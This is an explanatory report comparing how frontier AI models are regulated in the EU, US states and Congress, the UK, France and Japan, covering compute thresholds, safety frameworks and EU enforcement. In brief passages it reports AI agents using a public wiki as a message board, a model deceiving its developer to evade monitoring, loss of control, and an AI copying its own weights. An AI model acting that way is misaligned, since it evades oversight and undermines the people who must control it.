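# How Frontier AI Models Are Regulated in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, France and Japan

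## What frontier-model regulation is and where each regime stands

Frontier-model regulation is the body of laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements through which governments try to limit severe harm from the most capable AI models. It applies to a small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legislators are mostly concerned with very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have binding rules in force, and New York and Illinois have enacted theirs. The US federal government, Britain and Japan rely mainly on voluntary cooperation from companies.

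### Models and uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems. A model that met this definition in 2023 no longer does. Such a shifting definition is awkward in a statute, because a company has to know whether the law covers it. Legislators therefore use a measurable substitute, most often training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, not the number performed per second.

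The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, for example, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that its developer has used more than a set amount of compute to train. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and the capacity to adapt to many distinct tasks. The compute total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model).

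Most AI rules govern particular uses of AI. If an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, a law on automated hiring binds the employer, and perhaps the vendor, and regulators check whether the ranking is fair. If a program reads X-rays, a medical regulator checks whether it finds tumours. Both programs already have a defined purpose, so a regulator can test how well they serve it.

A frontier model has no such fixed purpose when its training ends. The same model may be built into both the hiring program and the X-ray program, and a third customer may ask it for help with a nerve agent. A rule that applies only once a model is put to a particular use may take effect too late to prevent that harm. A model can also be dangerous without any customers, because a thief can copy its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) or the developer can run it in-house. The FRONTIER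 Act therefore calls for developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it.

Frontier-model duties fall on the developer, so most businesses are not subject to them. The law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says that under a House discussion draft of June 2026, companies that merely use AI in their daily operations would mostly fall outside the frontier requirements. The EU AI Act regulates both uses and models, with one set of duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and another for general-purpose models.

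Whether a law regulates models or their uses can also determine which government may pass it. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June draft would have displaced for three years state laws on model development, including training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions, while states kept consumer protection and product liability. The two categories can overlap, since a product-liability suit may hold a developer responsible for its model because of what happened in a single use.

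### The tools that recur

The same instruments appear almost everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and mitigate their models' risks, and publish the framework, at least in redacted form.

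A coverage threshold determines which models and companies a law applies to. It is usually based on training compute, and often on revenue or spending too, so that small firms are not covered. Any fixed threshold eventually becomes outdated. Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, reports that critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued its threshold could come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

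The safety framework is the developer's written plan for severe risks. It sets out which capabilities count as dangerous, how the developer looks for them, what it does when it finds them, and how it decides whether to release a model. A model report describes a single model's risks, the tests the developer ran on it, and the safeguards in place.

Schuett and colleagues give the best-known defence of letting companies write the plans by which the public will judge them. They argue that a detailed government rulebook would quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, because the risks are not yet well understood, safety practices are young, and developers know more than regulators do. They recommend that governments start with broad principles and become more specific as they learn. But they also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they pair the principles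 with close oversight and an urgent build-up of regulators' expertise. A law that adopts the self-written framework without the oversight therefore follows only part of their advice.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, likewise recommends that lawmakers start by requiring disclosure, because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, is less patient, saying in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself." California's law has been in effect for less than a year, too short a time to settle the matter.

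In government testing, government specialists try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. Testing is most useful when they have access before release, while the developer can still change the model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. CSIS reports that by June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

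Incident-reporting rules require a developer to tell a government when something has gone badly wrong. The FRONTIER Act's list, for example, includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California and the EU's Code of Practice set deadlines that depend on the incident's severity.

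Legislators agree least about outside audits. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required third-party evaluation, but the requirement was dropped before signature, and California's bill gained the same requirement in July 2025 and later lost it. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois made outside audits compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of large frontier developers. The very largest would also need assessments by independent verification organisations, which are federally licensed private auditors.

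Penalties are mostly civil fines. The newer state bills that CSIS examined no longer include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. More recent proposals in Washington would give the government a related power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over one such draft, and the outline from Jacobs and her colleagues includes emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

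Regimes with similar tools can target different harms. American texts focus on catastrophic risk, which they define by mass casualties or damage above a billion dollars. The EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

### What gives a rule its force

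A company that breaks a binding law faces consequences. It can drop a voluntary commitment when it no longer finds it worth keeping, though doing so publicly can be embarrassing. The EU's Code of Practice falls between the two. Developers don't have to sign it, but the duties behind it are law, and a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets them.

An American executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where Congress has already given the president the power to do so. When President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply. The order required developers of models above a compute threshold to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. As Schuett and colleagues noted,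 the threshold was above every system then in existence, so the requirement was mainly meant for future models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which required no vote in Congress. CSIS credits the order's compute threshold with inspiring those in later American bills.

Trump's June 2026 order created only a voluntary scheme, in which participating companies give the government access to their models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

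Power in the United States is also split between the federal government and the states. A state may regulate AI developers unless federal law prevents it. A valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress has passed no general frontier-model statute, so the states have been able to act. An executive order cannot cancel state laws by itself, so Trump's order of December 2025 works indirectly, through a task force meant to challenge state AI laws in court and through possible limits on federal funds.

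The bills in Congress differ on what should happen to the state laws. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the bill as introduced would take over transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting from California, New York and Illinois. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", on which states could build stronger protections. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) raises the possibility that the state laws could converge until they amount to a national standard without an act of Congress.

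The European arrangement is simpler because the AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states, unlike a directive, which each country implements through its own laws. France therefore needs no separate frontier-model statute and cannot exempt French developers from the Act's duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole Union. The Act also covers British companies that offer these models on the EU market, even though Britain is outside the EU.

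### From promises to statutes

Regulation began with voluntary promises in 2023, when several developers made safety commitments to the White House. That year Biden also issued his order, and Britain hosted the first global summit on frontier AI safety and founded its AI Safety Institute. The EU completed the AI Act in mid-2024. The US federal government changed course in 2025. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order and then published an action plan against "red tape and onerous regulation", and Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July. That same year, states enacted the first American frontier statutes, California's SB 53 in September and New York's RAISE Act in December. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls California "the test bed for frontier model governance". In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the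 release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly explored government review of models before release, but settled for the voluntary scheme in June. Illinois enacted its law in the middle of the year, and members of the House produced a series of federal drafts.

### Where each regime stands in December 2026

| Regime | Instrument | Legal status | Dates | Responsible body |
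|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | Binding, in force | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| California | SB 53 | Binding, in force | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services for incident reports |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services |
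| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted | Mid-2026 | State authorities |
| US federal executive | Executive order on pre-release access; CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary for developers | Order of June 2026 | CAISI, for the testing agreements |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925); SAFE AI Act; Senate draft | A bill, an outline and a draft; none is law | July, November and September 2026 | Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act |
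| United Kingdom | Government testing by agreement | Voluntary; no frontier-model statute | Institute dates from November 2023 | AI Security Institute |
| France | EU AI Act; national evaluation institute (INESIA) | Binding through EU law; no separate French statute | As for the EU; INESIA dates from January 2025 | AI Office; INESIA has no power to fine |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | In force, without penalties for developers | Full effect since September 2025 | AI Strategic Headquarters, in the Cabinet |

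Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, but it mostly consists of tasks for the government and requests that companies cooperate. Lawyers call this soft law, meaning official expectations with no penalty for ignoring them.

The row for Congress is the most likely to change soon. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs announced on 19 November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was then an outline with no bill text. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold both chambers in the next Congress, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Senator Chris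 Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate majority, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies. To pass such a law, a Democratic Congress would still need either President Trump's support or enough votes to override his veto.

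## Which models and developers the rules cover

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and then use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Britain and Japan have no numerical threshold because neither places enforceable duties on frontier developers.

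| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | No size test |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" if revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" if, over 36 months, revenue exceeded $50 million and AI spending reached $1 billion; "very large" at $5 billion and $10 billion |

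### A presumption in Europe, a definition in the states

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large training run, so they can usually calculate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

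The provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII requires it to consider the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how widely people use the model. The Act presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation, and the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself through secondary legislation. The Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright start at a much lower threshold, about 10^23 operations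 according to CSIS.

The American state laws define a frontier developer by training compute alone, and a developer can't contest the classification. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer in California is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Revenue, including that of affiliates, matters only in deciding who is a large frontier developer. CSIS misreads the $500 million revenue threshold as a condition of any coverage in California, but a small company above the compute threshold still has some duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that New York and Illinois also apply their revenue test only to large developers.

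California considered a design closer to the European one. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. They replaced it with an annual report from the state's Department of Technology, which can only advise.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and adds research spending to the size test. The version that went to the U.S. House of Representatives in July defines that spending broadly, so spending on security and safety evaluation also counts towards coverage. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. *Policy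 can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released an updated version in November, so the July figures may not be final.

The state and federal size tests cover different companies. Suppose three companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. A laboratory that has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million is large under the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but not in California. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in annual sales that has spent $600 million on AI over three years is large in California but not under the federal bill. A laboratory with no product and $5 billion from investors is large under neither.

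### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

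Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful historical case because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the European threshold and 38 per cent of the Californian one. The same network would have crossed the European threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

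Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N in the formula should include only the parameters active for that token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, could be trained on 20 trillion tokens with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. None of the laws distinguishes operations by numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips can do 8-bit operations much faster.

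The formula also leaves out everything after the main training run. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count this later work, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them.

The rules are less settled on synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. The AI Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) count the computation used to generate it toward the training total. The American texts don't mention it, so a developer could argue that generating the text is not part of training. The amount of computation is usually small. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, which would matter only if the model being trained were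 already close to a threshold.

### Modified and open-weight models

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes a provider itself only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

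California's SB 53 has a similar effect, but through a different rule. A lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still above 10^26 operations, because the total includes the original training run. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute. A hospital that adapts a frontier model to its own records therefore takes on none of a frontier developer's duties. The original developer is responsible for changes it makes itself, but the statute seems to make nobody responsible for a dangerous change made by someone else.

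Earlier bills tried to close that gap. The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered some fine-tuned versions if the fine-tuning used more than $10 million of computing. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output), with a cost threshold of $5 million. CSIS links this tier, which New York later dropped, to the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in January 2025. It also points out that, because the tier named a specific technique, it would not have covered small, powerful models built in other ways.

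An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This makes sense because once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them or stop other people from training the safeguards away.

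### Anthropic's disclosure and California's line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic is apparently not leaving out the later stages of training.

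SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training compute alone. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is therefore not a frontier model in California, however capable it is. The law's duties for each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report at release, don't apply to it.

Anthropic itself very probably remains covered. Training one model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and the words "has trained" set no time limit. Kaplan's statement was about most of the year's models, so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, thinks these may include Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic would then still need a safety framework under California law, but it would only have to cover the models above 10^26. A competitor that reached the same capabilities without crossing the line would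 have no obligations under SB 53.

Some models might still be covered because a developer that continues training one of its older models has to add the old compute to the new. Nesov believes that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue training older models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's totals include this earlier training, and Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

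The EU's rules are less likely to miss a capable model trained with less compute. A model trained with a fifth of the compute set by California's threshold would still be at twice the EU's threshold, and the European Commission could designate a capable model that fell below both, bringing it under the rules.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the statute's definitions. The stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development. Kaplan's disclosure is strong evidence that the current definition misses some of them.

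Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, three days after the disclosure. The bill would lower the threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It was probably not written as a reply to Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supports the bill, describes it as carrying out the state's November recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises those recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies.

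### Whether something other than compute would work better

Legislators repeatedly use compute to decide which models to cover because a developer can calculate it before training begins. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three criteria for the state's annual review: how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first two well, but outsiders can have great difficulty verifying it, as the Claude figures show.

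The deeper objection is that compute measures the effort put into training a model rather than the danger the law is meant to address. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The law firm ZwillGen notes that lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller systems may pose risks in the future. Better training methods are making such risks more likely. Nesov gives an example based on his own guesses. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations.

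There is also pressure to raise the threshold. In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the trend. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will be able to afford training runs that only a few laboratories could pay for in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B is above 10^25 but is no longer a frontier model. A single number can't account for both cheaper computing, which is a reason to raise the threshold, and better methods, which are a reason to lower it.

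Testing a model's capabilities directly would come closest to measuring what legislators care about. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whatever it cost to train. But a developer can't run the test until the model exists, and a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Testing for dangerous capabilities is also one of the main duties the rules impose, so a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the rules required it to. A low compute threshold could determine who has to run the tests, and the results could then determine who has the remaining duties.

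Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as a simpler stand-in for capability. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits on their progress. Pretraining loss would have a serious gap as a legal threshold because it does not account for reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

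Developer size is easier to check because accountants already audit revenue. Using it also spares start-ups and would largely answer Sacks's objection. But used alone, it would treat a rich company with a harmless model as a greater concern than a poor one with a dangerous model. The laboratories with the most computing power may also have few sales.

A threshold based on research spending is better at covering a laboratory that has raised billions but sells little. It can also count the failed experiments that preceded a cheap final training run. CSIS notes that R1 reportedly cost $6 million, while the total computing bill that led to it seems to have been much higher. A Michigan bill tries to cover such cases by combining a $5 million threshold for the model's cost with a $100 million threshold for spending on model development over the previous twelve months. But spending figures depend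 on accounting choices, such as how a company values chips it already owns or divides an engineer's time between AI and other work. The FRONTIER Act weakens its spending test by also requiring $50 million in revenue, which excludes a laboratory with no product.

Designation is the only one of these methods that can cover a single dangerous model whatever its developer's size or budget. It gives the regulator a lot of discretion and leaves companies less certain whether the rules apply to them. It can also be slow, since officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and hear the developer's objections, possibly after the model is already in use. It therefore works better as a supplement to a threshold than as a replacement. For American legislators, the most promising combination is probably a 10^25 threshold, a spending test to protect small companies, and a power to designate models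 that the other two tests miss. The European Union has the threshold and the designation power. California has none of the three, though AB 1's lower threshold would supply the first.

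## The European Union: Article 55 and how it is enforced

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models in the EU's systemic-risk category to test those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By early December 2026, the Commission's AI Office had demanded information from dozens of developers and was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not publicly opened such proceedings, ordered a change to a model or fined anyone.

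### The four duties

Article 55 first requires the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, to evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers behave like attackers. They may disguise a request for a nerve-agent recipe as chemistry homework, or give the model hacking tools and watch how far it gets into a practice network. These tests can show what a determined person could get out of the model, which an ordinary benchmark made up of plain requests does not measure.

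The provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the Union market and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build. A model that lets thousands of amateurs attack hospital networks probably meets this definition, while a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice doesn't. The assessment must cover risks from a model's development, sale and use.

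Providers must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has reported in time. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a case from September, when OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks.

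The last duty is cybersecurity. The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, above all against theft of the weights. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). An AI could do this by copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control.

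Article 53 adds lighter duties for every general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

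### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter gives a good deal of guidance on testing but leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the developer. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divide the work into ten commitments, from identifying risks to reporting incidents.

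Every signatory has to consider four risks, whatever its model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The signatory must then look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each one it identifies.

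For each of the four listed risks, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For example, a developer might place a model in tier 1 for cyberattacks if it can exploit publicly known flaws, tier 2 if it can find new flaws in widely used software, and tier 3 if it can break into a well-defended company without human help. The developer's safety framework must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

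The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. If the developer in the example needs tier 3 safeguards for a tier 3 model, it should add them before a model passes every tier 3 test. When it finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing with development, release or use. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster, so two companies could both follow it and reach different decisions from similar test results.

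As a partial check on its own tests, a signatory generally has to bring in qualified independent evaluators. It can skip them if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searches early and can't find anyone suitable. In the second case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test for bioweapons capabilities, but a developer that prefers to avoid outsiders could try to use it.

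The AI Office receives the unredacted safety framework and model report. The report must explain why the company considers the model's remaining risk acceptable. The public may see only summaries, which signatories publish where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### One model from notification to monitoring

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. It reserves the chips and notifies the Commission on 1 March. Under Samwald and colleagues' timetable, it has four weeks, until 29 March, to confirm its framework. It must also do so at least two weeks before release, so to release the model on 5 April, it would have to confirm the framework by 22 March. The company sends the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

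During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points described in the framework. It might test the model each time the training compute doubles. In one of these tests, in May, the model finds software flaws that its predecessor missed. The company therefore has to look more closely, and may need to start the full assessment early.

The company must carry out the full assessment before release. It reviews research, past incidents and forecasts, tests the model thoroughly, works out how an attack might unfold and estimates how likely and how serious it would be. It concludes that the cyber risk is too high, so it restricts the model's most sensitive functions to vetted security firms and adds monitoring for suspicious accounts. It then repeats the assessment and finds the risk acceptable.

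The company releases the model in September and gives the AI Office its model report. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version. The company doesn't need a licence or the AI Office's approval to release the model. If officials disagree with the company's conclusions, they have to use their enforcement powers, possibly after customers have started using the model.

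After release, the company watches how people use the model and gives independent evaluators access for further study. It reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on it. While the model remains among the company's most capable, the company generally has to update the model report every six months. If a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the company has to report the incident by a deadline that depends on how severe the incident is, and reconsider whether its safeguards are good enough.

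### Who has signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported on the Code's first 26 signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, and xAI, which has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| Position | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta | Through the Code |
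| Signed Safety and Security only | xAI | Through the Code for Article 55, by other means for transparency and copyright |
| Refused | Meta | By other means |

Most of the full signatories are probably too small to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters to only a few of them. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) notes that Meta had already announced that it would not sign the Code when the first list of signatories came out. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said at the time that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

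Meta still has the Article 55 duties and faces the same fines as a signatory. Signatories can point to the Code, which the Commission has already accepted as adequate, while Meta has to design its own method and persuade the Commission that it provides "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code, and the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

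Signing the Code gives a company limited protection. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The two companies that now face possible proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed all three chapters.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office usually starts by requesting information. A company that ignores the first request can receive another, and Euractiv reports that it risks a fine if it ignores that one too. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply can also lead to a fine.

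If documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the source code, the weights and the same level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see which tests the officials are running. This is useful because a provider that knew the tests could prepare its model for them.

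The scientific panel's alerts can lead the Commission to investigate a model as well as designate one. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority can issue an alert, after which the Commission can request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. The panel has not publicly issued an alert, but the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

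The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 93, it can order risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, so the AI Office's capacity to test models is especially important. Cornelißen notes that a structured dialogue usually comes before an order, and that the Commission can make the provider's promises legally binding.

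In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent breach of the Act. This power comes from the implementing regulation. The AI Act authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, so a company might well argue in court that a temporary ban exceeds that authority.

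A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. It generally must act within five years of the conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

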